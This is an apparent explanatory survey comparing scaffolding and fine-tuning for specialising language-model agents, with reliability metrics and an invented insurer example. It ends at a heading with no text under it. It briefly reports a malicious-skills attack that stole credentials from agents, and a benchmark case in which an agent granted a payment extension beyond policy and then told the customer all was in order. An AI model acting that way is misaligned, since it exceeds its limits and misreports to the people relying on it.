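# Specialising language-model agents by scaffolding and prompting instead of fine-tuning: how each works, how each fails, and which is more reliable

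## Two ways to specialise an agent: changing what surrounds the model or changing its weights

A language-model agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as looking things up, running programs, and writing to files or databases, until the work is done. Most organisations that want an agent for one domain, such as insurance or chip design, start from a general model that another company has trained. They can then change what surrounds the model, meaning the instructions it reads, the tools it can use and the program that controls it. Or they can train the model further on material from the domain, which changes the model itself. The two routes require different resources and fail in different ways, and an organisation that needs the job done correctly every time has to decide which knowledge to train into the model and which to supply from outside it.

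### The model and the loop

A language model reads text and produces a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Apart from some deliberate randomness in picking each token, the output depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is all the text the model reads at one step. Nothing else carries over from one call to the next, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the bare model a "stateless text-completion engine". Anything an organisation wants the model to take into account must therefore be in the weights or the context.

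An agent is such a model running in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text naming a tool and its inputs. The program, not the model, runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

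Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent makes four passes through the loop: it runs the tests and gets three failures; reads the two relevant files; edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass; and writes a sentence reporting the fix.

The model retains nothing between calls, so every call has to contain the history so far. That history grows, but each model has a context window, which limits the total number of input and output tokens in one call. When a long run approaches the limit, the program replaces the older part of the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to keep standing rules in a file that the program inserts into every request.

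### An invented insurer

In this invented example, an American health insurer uses an agent to decide requests for treatment approval. A doctor asks whether the insurer will pay for a treatment, such as a knee operation. The agent reads the request, looks up the patient's plan, finds the medical policy for that operation, compares it with the patient's records, asks for anything missing, and drafts and files a decision. Each case takes 12 steps, and 2,000 cases arrive a day, so the model runs 24,000 times a day.

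The fictional insurer is subject to real rules. Since 1 January 2026, many American insurers have had 72 hours to answer an urgent request and seven calendar days to answer any other, and must give a specific reason for each denial, according to AAMC's *CMS Releases Interoperability and Prior Authorization Final Rule*. The rule covers Medicare Advantage plans and insurers on the federal exchanges, among others (fact sheet from CMS, the federal agency that issued the rule, 2024). State laws also limit how insurers use AI. In Washington State, health plans may use it to approve requests under certain conditions, but a licensed provider must review any denial on grounds of medical necessity (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven such laws from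 that year.

This agent has five kinds of needs. It needs facts, such as which treatments a plan covers, what the current policy requires and what the patient has already tried. These must be exact, and some change every week. It needs a procedure, such as checking eligibility before medical need and requesting missing records before deciding. It needs a format, since the letter must state a specific reason and the claims system accepts only certain codes. It needs judgement, because a policy may require that "conservative treatment has failed", and someone must decide whether six weeks of half-attended physiotherapy counts. Experienced reviewers may agree on such cases without being able to write down the rule they use. Finally, it needs hard limits. It may not deny a request without a clinician, miss a deadline or access the records of patients outside the case. Breaking these limits even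 once is more serious than writing a clumsy letter, since a denial that no clinician saw breaks the law.

### What surrounds the model

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, put the anatomy into one line: an agentic model is a language model plus a harness. Many papers use that word, after the straps that tie a horse to a cart. Others say scaffold, and some reserve "scaffold" for what a developer prepares beforehand and "harness" for the program that runs it. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, reject the distinction, since the running program keeps rebuilding what the developer prepared. Scaffold, then, means everything around the model that makes it an agent.

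Gertler and colleagues divide it into eight parts. They derived the list from coding agents and only hypothesise that it fits other kinds of work, but it fits the insurer well.

| Part of the scaffold | What it contributes | In the invented insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and control of steps | Breaks the task down, orders the steps and decides when to stop | Eligibility first, then medical need, then the letter |
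| Context and memory | Selects what the model reads at each step and keeps notes between steps or sessions | The policy passage for this operation; notes on what the doctor has already sent |
| Tools | Turn the model's text into actions | Search the policy store, open a patient record, file a decision |
| Instructions and skills | Supply standing guidance and written procedures, some of which the agent opens only when a case calls for them | "Quote the policy clause behind every decision"; a folder on knee surgery |
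| Sandbox | Sets the technical boundary on files, networks and programs | No route to records outside the case |
| Permissions | Sort actions into automatic, needing approval and forbidden | Approvals go out; denials wait for a clinician |
| Checks and logs | Test the output and record what happened | Reject a letter without a reason; store every step |
| Runtime | Handles retries, time limits and saved progress | Resume after a database failure; alert staff before a deadline |

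An instruction and a permission can have the same wording but work quite differently. As an instruction, "Never deny without a clinician" is text in the context, and the model usually acts on it. As a permission, it is program code that prevents the denial from being filed. Anthropic's software lets developers attach such code, called hooks, to points in the loop. A hook runs outside the context and can block a tool call before it executes, returning a rejection message to the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) includes this kind of control in its minimal definition, which requires a loop, tools, context management, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The definition requires neither fine-tuning nor a particular model.

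The scaffold can greatly affect how many tasks a model solves. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% inside one coding product and 12% inside another. The products differ in many ways, and nobody equalised the computation they used, so the sixfold gap is a loose measure of the scaffold's effect. A tighter comparison ran the same model on the same 169 software-repair tasks, with little room in the context, and changed one package of scaffold settings. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72.

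### What training changes

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's weights for a task or domain. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example inputs paired with the desired outputs, such as past requests and the letters that senior reviewers approved. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or person scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of plain domain text, such as manuals or source code, as it did with other text in its original training. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells all three and suggests continued pretraining for customers with large volumes of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning doesn't have to alter every weight. LoRA, a common method that uses fewer computing resources, trains a small added matrix for each chosen layer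 and leaves the original weights unchanged.

A fine-tuned model still needs a scaffold to provide its loop, tools and permissions, so the choice is whether to put the domain knowledge in that scaffold or in the model's weights.

Knowledge in the scaffold is text or code that the agent reads or runs on every task that needs it. A reviewer at the insurer can find the line "ask for the physiotherapy notes before judging a knee operation", change it, and restore the old version if the change turns out badly. However, nobody can tell from reading the line whether the model will follow it. Such text also takes up context. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* that standing instructions add their full length to the context on every turn, while a skill adds only a short description until the agent opens it. If the insurer puts a 5,000-token rulebook into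 its standing instructions, the model reads 120 million tokens of rulebook a day. Providers can reuse the computation for unchanged text at the start of the context, which lowers the bill, but the rulebook still leaves less room for the patient's file.

Trained knowledge takes no room in the context. Training stores it by slightly changing many weights that the model also uses for everything else, so no line corresponds to the physiotherapy rule. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *EMMA* that such a model can be "neither inspected nor selectively corrected". That slightly overstates the problem, since the insurer can check the model's outputs on test cases. But when a test case fails, fixing it in the weights requires more training, and then everything else has to be checked again.

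### The case for scaffolding

First, scaffolding can be changed faster than weights. When the insurer revises a policy, it can replace a document and rerun its test cases the same day. Badhe and colleagues argue more generally that the routines agents need depend on tools and organisational conventions that change more often than models are retrained.

Many failures also have small causes that a change to text or code can fix. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, report that agents on a software-repair benchmark often committed their changes too early and so submitted an empty answer. Adding a check of the pending changes before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. In data-analysis tasks, they saw agents grade their own statistical models on the data used to fit them. The base model could do a proper validation, but did so reliably only once the scaffold called for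 it. The base model already has the ability to avoid errors like these, so a written rule is the easiest fix to try.

Scaffolding is also easier to inspect. If a patient appeals, the insurer can produce the instructions, the policy passage and the log of steps behind the decision, whereas a tendency trained into the weights leaves no such record.

Finally, a scaffold works with whatever model is best at the moment, including models whose owners do not let customers train them. According to its *Deprecations* notice, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model.

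The drawback of scaffolding is that somebody who understands both treatment approval and language models has to write the instructions, build the tools and review the failures. Niu and colleagues describe hand-built agent systems as needing less computation but more work from experts, who must start again for each new domain.

### The case for training

Some knowledge is easier to show than to write down, such as the reviewers' sense of when physiotherapy has "failed" or a company's private programming conventions. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, reports on AWS's site that a small Amazon model, after two stages of training on the company's own code, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at producing the right function calls and by 16 at writing new code. This is a customer's testimonial on a seller's page, the comparison is with a 2025 model, and it is unclear how much of the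 company's code Sonnet 4.5 had in its context. Still, training could plausibly teach a model the patterns of a codebase too large for its context window.

Another argument for fine-tuning is consistency. An instruction works only if it reaches the context and the model gives it enough attention among thousands of other tokens, whereas a trained habit is present at every call. Whether that habit holds up as well on unusual cases has to be tested.

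Speed and price also favour training. Training can bring a small model up to a large one's standard on a narrow task, and a small model with a short context answers faster and costs less, which adds up over 24,000 calls a day. AWS, which sells training services, says that prompts and retrieval (searching a document store and placing the passages in the context) work well for fitting general models into applications, but argues that business-critical work needs training to meet its targets for accuracy, cost and response time.

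The boldest claim is that scaffolding can improve an agent only so far. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) had one model repeatedly rewrite the scaffold of an agent that ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and train). The agent had to pick the right criminal charge out of 191 from the facts of a Chinese court case. Scaffold changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, where it stalled. Reinforcement learning raised it to 70.1%, and *SIA* concludes that training builds "domain intuition that no prompt or scaffold can instil".

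The details support a narrower conclusion, that in this case training made progress after scaffold edits had stopped helping. The best scaffold had settled on a conventional statistical text classifier, and the training rewarded the model for writing better classifier programs, so it is far from clear that the weights gained any knowledge of criminal law. According to the paper, the rewards came from running those programs on the test cases, which probably inflates the final figure. The stall at 50% is also only where one automated search stopped, and a lawyer free to change the scaffold might have got further.

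The insurer would at least have plenty of training data. At 2,000 cases a day, it collects half a million decisions in a working year, several times the 86,000 examples used to fine-tune a model that AWS advertises for energy-market analysis. But those decisions also reflect policies the insurer has since withdrawn and mistakes its reviewers made, and a model trained on them learns those too.

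## What reliability means for an agent and how it is measured

Benchmarks are fixed sets of test tasks with a way of marking them. Most report an average success rate, the share of attempts that an agent gets right. Reliability is whether the agent does a given job correctly every time. Suppose the insurer's agent gets 78% of its test cases right. It may decide every knee operation request correctly and always fail on rare cancers, or it may approve a knee operation on Monday and turn down an identical one on Tuesday. The average is the same, but the insurer can hand over decisions on knee operations only in the first case.

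### How errors compound over many steps

The insurer's agent takes 12 steps per case. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.98^12, or about 78%, so about 430 of the 2,000 daily cases contain an error. To get 99% of cases right, the agent could make only about one error in 1,200 steps. Even at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

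This arithmetic is a useful warning but a poor forecast, because real steps are not independent. Errors cause more errors. Once the insurer's agent has opened the wrong patient's plan, the remaining steps all build on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time straight after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. For agents operating a computer's screen and keyboard, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%.

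This clustering leaves more runs free of errors than there would be if errors were independent, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. An agent with the software-engineering rates would get about 4.8% of its steps wrong over time. With independent errors, it would get 12 steps right in a row 55% of the time. With clustering, it would do so 0.97^12, or 69%, of the time.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes the opposite, that correlated errors make long tasks fail faster than independence implies. Its derivation correctly shows that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run, but this doesn't mean that fewer runs are error-free. If all 12 of the insurer's steps succeeded or failed together, 98% of cases would be error-free instead of 78%.

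An agent that gets an error message can try again, so it can sometimes recover from a wrong step. In a simple model with invented parameters, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds that success on long runs depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. *Locating Hidden Failures* finds that real agents rarely notice their first mistake and usually fail to recover from it, and that the final state may still look correct. Faulty reasoning and planning account for 46% of first mistakes. Faulty actions account for 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes. A failed tool call late in a run therefore often results from a misreading much earlier.

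*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) shows that multiplying per-step success rates can underestimate how often an agent completes a whole task. The benchmark links up to 20 subtasks into a chain in which later ones depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately. If its successes were independent, it would complete a chain of 20 about 35% of the time, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that matter to it. The other likely cause is that a model that succeeds at early subtasks in a simulated setting tends to succeed at later ones there too. Per-step rates are therefore not enough to measure an agent's reliability, which requires running whole tasks several times each.

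### Succeeding on every attempt: pass^k

The usual measure of reliability over repeated runs is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench*, which tested customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. A language model played the customer, the agent had a policy document and tools for changing orders or bookings, and a program compared the final database with the correct one. Researchers on code generation already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where automatic tests can throw out the bad attempts. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k because a customer gets only one attempt.

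If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five runs, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%.

The best model in that test, GPT-4o, averaged about 61% on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Both numbers are long out of date, though comparing them is still instructive. A model with a 61% chance on every task would have a pass^8 of only 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

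How the successes are spread over the tasks matters a great deal. Compare two agents that both average 78.5%:

- The *erratic* agent has a 78.5% chance on every task. Its pass^5 is 0.785^5, or about 30%.
- The *split* agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 57% of the time on the others. Its pass^5 is about 53%, nearly all of it from the half that never fails.

An agent with average success rate a has a pass^k between a^k and a. Pass^k equals a^k when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task, and a when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

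The insurer would find the split agent much easier to deploy. If the cases it always gets right have something visible in common, such as being requests for routine scans, the agent can handle those 1,000 cases a day alone and pass the rest to staff. The erratic agent's 430 daily errors could be in any of the 2,000 cases, so someone has to check them all. Princeton researchers made this point to NIST, the American standards agency, in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which says that targeted fixes are possible when failures fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when they are unpredictable.

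If nobody can tell the easy cases from the hard ones in advance, the split agent's errors are as numerous and as hard to find as the erratic agent's. The insurer never receives the same request five times, but repeating a request in testing shows where the outcome depends on chance, and so where two patients with the same facts could get different answers.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only part of reliability. Doctors word the same request differently, databases time out, and a wrong payment does more harm than a badly formatted date. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from how engineers assess systems in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time. Robustness is whether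 it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. The paper's 12 measures all run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
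| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between two runs' shares of each action type |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's action sequence into another's, divided by the longer sequence's length |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average, over cost, time and similar quantities, of standard deviation ÷ mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with injected tool failures ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
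| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool names |
| | Wording | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
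| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average weight of the worst violation, over tasks that have one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for a task that it passes half the time. The erratic agent scores about 0.32 and the split agent about 0.51. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is of little use without the success rate. The formula in the team's February 2026 preprint gave every task with mixed results the same score, because it divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), which is the same variance up to a constant. Readers noticed the error, and the later version corrects it.

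The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times. In additional runs, the team reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

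Over those 24 months accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, puts outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but that range predates the correction and is best treated as rough. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

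Most models coped well with injected tool failures, but several did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded, especially on GAIA. Newer models' stated confidence matches their overall success rates better, but on GAIA they have become no better at telling which of their answers are wrong. An insurer that let its agent use its own confidence to decide which cases to pass to a human would be relying on one of the weakest abilities measured. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

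The study used one scaffold per benchmark, so its results can't separate the model's inconsistency from the scaffold's. That distinction matters when choosing between scaffolding and training. The study also turned off random token sampling wherever the model allowed it, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

An agent that is always right is also always consistent, so sufficiently accurate models might need no separate work on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but argue that current models are far from it. In their plain-language account, they say that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate problem. For the insurer, 99.9% means two wrong cases a day and 99.999% means one every 50 days. They expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to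 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they acknowledge that extending the recent trend in a straight line would bring full reliability within three years. Their data can't test this judgement about the difficulty.

### A test in construction finance

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) contains imitations of 35 programs that an American construction company's finance team might use for accounting, payroll, billing and banking. It has 1,014 task descriptions, of which 40 had working automatic checks when Srivastava ran the main experiment. The checks compare the records before and after each run, and fail an agent that makes a change nobody asked for or that moves money instead of preparing the payment for a person to approve.

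Three open-weight models attempted each of the 40 tasks five times. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average, 0.67, but its pass^5, the share of tasks it passed on all five attempts, was only 0.38. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.54 but had a slightly higher pass^5 than DeepSeek, 0.40. Qwen3-235B averaged 0.45 and had a pass^5 of 0.30. With only 40 tasks, the margins of error are wide (0.24 to 0.53 for DeepSeek's pass^5), so the order of the models is uncertain. The gap between DeepSeek's average and its pass^5 is more certain, because both scores come from the same model on the same tasks.

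Srivastava had also switched off deliberate randomness, so he attributes the differences between runs to the shared servers that ran the models. A server handles many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the rounding in the calculations enough to alter a tool call. A company that rents a model on shared servers would face the same variation.

The breakdown by type of work is more useful to a finance director than the headline drop. DeepSeek passed all six payroll tasks and five of the six month-end closing tasks on every attempt. On the 18 tasks in billing, supplier invoices and moving data between systems, single attempts succeeded between 30% and 43% of the time, and it got none of the tasks right all five times. This is close to the split agent, and a manager can see the dividing line, which is the type of work.

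Even the payroll result, 30 successes in 30 attempts, is limited evidence of reliability. An agent with a true failure rate of 10% would do as well about one time in 25. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. These attempts need to cover many different tasks, because repeating six tasks shows little about how the agent would do on a seventh. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) offers a way to include the uncertainty across attempts, tasks and scenarios in the final estimate.

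### Results for newer models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and several universities, reports the largest recent set of repeated runs. Each model attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times inside the same scaffold. The tasks covered retail, travel, car insurance and internal staff support, and a program compared the final records with the correct ones.

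| Model | Average success | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 (open-weight) | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-5.4 beats GPT-6 Astra by seven points on average, but GPT-6 Astra has nearly twice as many tasks that it never got wrong. GPT-5.4 might suit a company whose staff check every result, because it fails completely on fewer tasks, while GPT-6 Astra would be better for a company that wants to leave some of the work unattended. Li and colleagues report pass^20 as 47.5% for Claude Opus 5, 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.6% for GPT-5.4. Their formula gives some credit for tasks that an agent passed 18 or 19 times, but the Claude figure seems to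 leave this credit out, since it exactly matches Claude's count of perfect tasks. The counts of perfect tasks are therefore safer to compare.

The failures were also hard to spot. In an analysis of about 80,000 failed attempts, 81% ended normally after the agent had changed something in the company's systems, and 67% also had no error message in the last tool response. In one car-insurance case, a customer asked for more time to pay. The agent looked up her history, saw that she had already had the maximum of two extensions in 12 months, and granted a third. It then told her that everything was in order, so anyone who judged the run by its final message would have counted it as a success.

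Strong models also score lower on much shorter tasks when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a set of 544 questions in groups of four variants, which models answer directly instead of acting as agents. The top five models get 96% to 98% on a single try. Requiring correct answers on every variant in all four tries lowered scores by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

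### What an average leaves out

An agent's average score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary. When agents repeated 50 benchmark tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), between 18% and 46% of the tasks gave varying scores, depending on the model. The overall averages barely moved because gains and losses cancelled out. In a set of 87 tasks, an agent passed 24 at least once in five attempts, but only 12 all five times.

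Whether a scaffold appears to help can also depend on the measure used. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a way of calculating how structures and materials behave. Compared with single-pass generation, a simple agent scaffold raised pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, for all six models. It raised pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, for only four. The best pass^3 was 78.8%, from Claude Opus 5 in a different scaffold, OpenHands.

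Few studies compare the pass^k of scaffolded and fine-tuned agents. *WRIT* (2026) reports pass^4 for small models after supervised fine-tuning. *FIRE* (2026) reports pass^2 for Codex with reliability rules added to its scaffold, but it tests only one model family and includes no fine-tuned agent for comparison. The two papers use different tasks and models, so their results can't be compared with each other.

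Li and colleagues came close to a direct comparison. They trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on tasks similar to the ones in their benchmark, and its average rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. But they published repeated-run results only for the models they hadn't trained. With an average of 60.8%, the trained model's pass^20 could be anywhere from practically zero to 60.8%. Before training, the model always got 38 tasks right, while GPT-6 Astra always got 231 right. The average doesn't show whether training made many of the model's occasional successes dependable or only somewhat more frequent.

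## Written instructions and skills

The simplest way to give an agent domain knowledge is to write it down. The text can go into the system prompt, which the scaffold sends to the model with every request, or into skills, which the agent opens when it needs them for a task. Both help most when they contain something the model doesn't already know, but the agent may not follow them.

### What a system prompt contains

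A general model can already write many kinds of letter and review a request in many ways, and a system prompt at the start of the context makes some of these much more likely than others. For an agent, that prompt should cover role, scope, policy, tool use and output format, and also when to ask, refuse or hand over to a person, as Bousetouane argues in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026). The insurer's prompt might look like this, with some worked examples added:

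| Part | In the insurer's prompt | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Role and scope | "You review treatment requests for one health plan. You do not advise patients." | The agent answers a patient's medical questions |
| Procedure | "Check eligibility first. Ask for missing records before judging medical need." | The order of steps differs from case to case |
| Policy | "Judge by the plan's policy, not by general medical opinion." | The agent falls back on what the model learned in training |
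| Output format | "Give one reason from the approved list and quote the clause." | The claims system rejects the decision |
| Examples | Three past requests with the letters that reviewers approved | Letters vary in tone and detail |
| Refusal and handover | "If the records contradict each other, pass the case to a clinician." | The agent picks one record and decides |

Bousetouane warns that a vague prompt leaves the model to guess the goal, while a very detailed one tends to contain conflicting rules. In an experiment, he gave the same model a poor, a structured or a hardened context. The better contexts produced better behaviour, and the poorest could be the cheapest per call yet produce the most dangerous behaviour. But his employer makes the tool that graded both the contexts and the behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how much a good prompt helps.

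### How a skill works

A skill is a folder with a main file, which begins with a name and a one-line description and continues with full instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. An agent uses it in four steps:

1. The scaffold puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context.
2. The agent compares the task with these descriptions. If a request for a knee operation arrives and one description reads "Use for knee surgery requests", the agent opens that skill's main file.
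3. The full instructions enter the context, and the agent works through them, opening reference documents if it needs them.
4. If the folder includes a script, the agent can run it instead of writing its own code. The insurer's script might count the weeks of physiotherapy in a patient's records.

As Badhe and colleagues define the term, a skill covers which actions to take, in what order, and what to do when one fails, whereas a tool performs a single action. An order to write every answer in a certain format is not a skill, because it applies to every task and stays in the context.

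Public collections hold about two million skills. A script in a skill can misuse the agent's access. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a large marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

### A controlled test of skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same tasks with and without skills. Its 87 tasks span eight fields, and all but six would take a human specialist more than an hour. Contributors wrote each skill for a class of problems, not for a particular task. The task instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to find it. A program marks each result as a pass or a fail. The team tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts per task in each condition, for 9,396 runs.

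Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination of model and scaffold improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1, both in OpenHands. The best result with skills was 67.3%, from GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, so even the strongest agent failed about a third of the time with expert instructions.

| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
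|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

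The team's explanation is that models have seen far more code and mathematics in training than specialised procedure. One task asked agents to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the function calls to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

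The scaffold affected how much a model gained from the same skills. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 42.1% in OpenHands. With skills, it passed 61.2% and 53.1% respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro with skills also did better in Google's own scaffold (60.8%) than in OpenHands (52.8%). GPT-5.5 with skills did about equally well in OpenAI's Codex and in OpenHands.

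Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Tasks with short and medium-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, but those with the longest skills gained only 0.7. This suggests that short, focused skills work better, but the comparison is between different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest skills. A better test would give the same task a short and a long version of the same skill.

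Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In the logs, some skills prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, replaced a better approach the model would have taken by itself, or required a program the agent couldn't debug.

The team also had three agents write their own skills before a fresh session attempted each task. Pass rates were lower than without skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Code, 11.3 for Codex and 11.5 for Gemini CLI, Google's scaffold. Some of the loss came from the set-up. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs the team examined, the agent never looked at the skills, and in Claude Code, writing them could use up the effort meant for the task. Some of the skills were also wrong. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, an agent replaced the expert's series of cross-checks with a single script whose limits were too loose to catch its own implausible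 output. These agents wrote their skills without learning from failed attempts, unlike the programs that rewrite an agent's instructions and keep the versions that score better.

### Skills outside the benchmark

The 16.6-point gain from skills on *SkillsBench* partly reflects selection that favoured them. The team chose skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

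Ordinary public skills help much less. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 of them on software tasks in real code projects. In 3,920 paired runs, the average pass rate rose from 76.6% to 76.9%, and 92 of the 98 skills had no statistically significant effect.

An agent might also do better simply because it has more text to read. *SkillCenter* (2026) tested this by giving agents either the three skills that a keyword search picked for the task or three irrelevant skills of the same length. The searched skills never beat the irrelevant ones. The right skill was decisive only when it contained knowledge the model lacked, such as conventions that appeared nowhere else.

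*RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) found a similar pattern in creative software. Skills raised average scores from 45.0% to 56.8%. The largest gains, 30 to 40 points, were in the game engine Unreal Engine 5, where agents without skills rarely assembled a working scene.

The agent also has to find the right skill, which gets harder as the collection grows. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose correctly 96% to 98% of the time from 16 to 32 skills, 78% from 128 and 64% from 256. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran the tasks from SkillsBench with a more realistic search. Pass rates fell when distracting skills were added beside the right ones, and fell again when agents had to search a collection of 34,000.

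Loading every available skill into the context can lower an agent's success rate. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on 360 tasks about economic data. They solved 28.1% without skills, 28.3% with five retrieved skills, and 11.4% with all 50 in the context. The retrieved skills helped slightly when one of them fitted the task and hurt slightly when none did.

### A rule holds only some of the time

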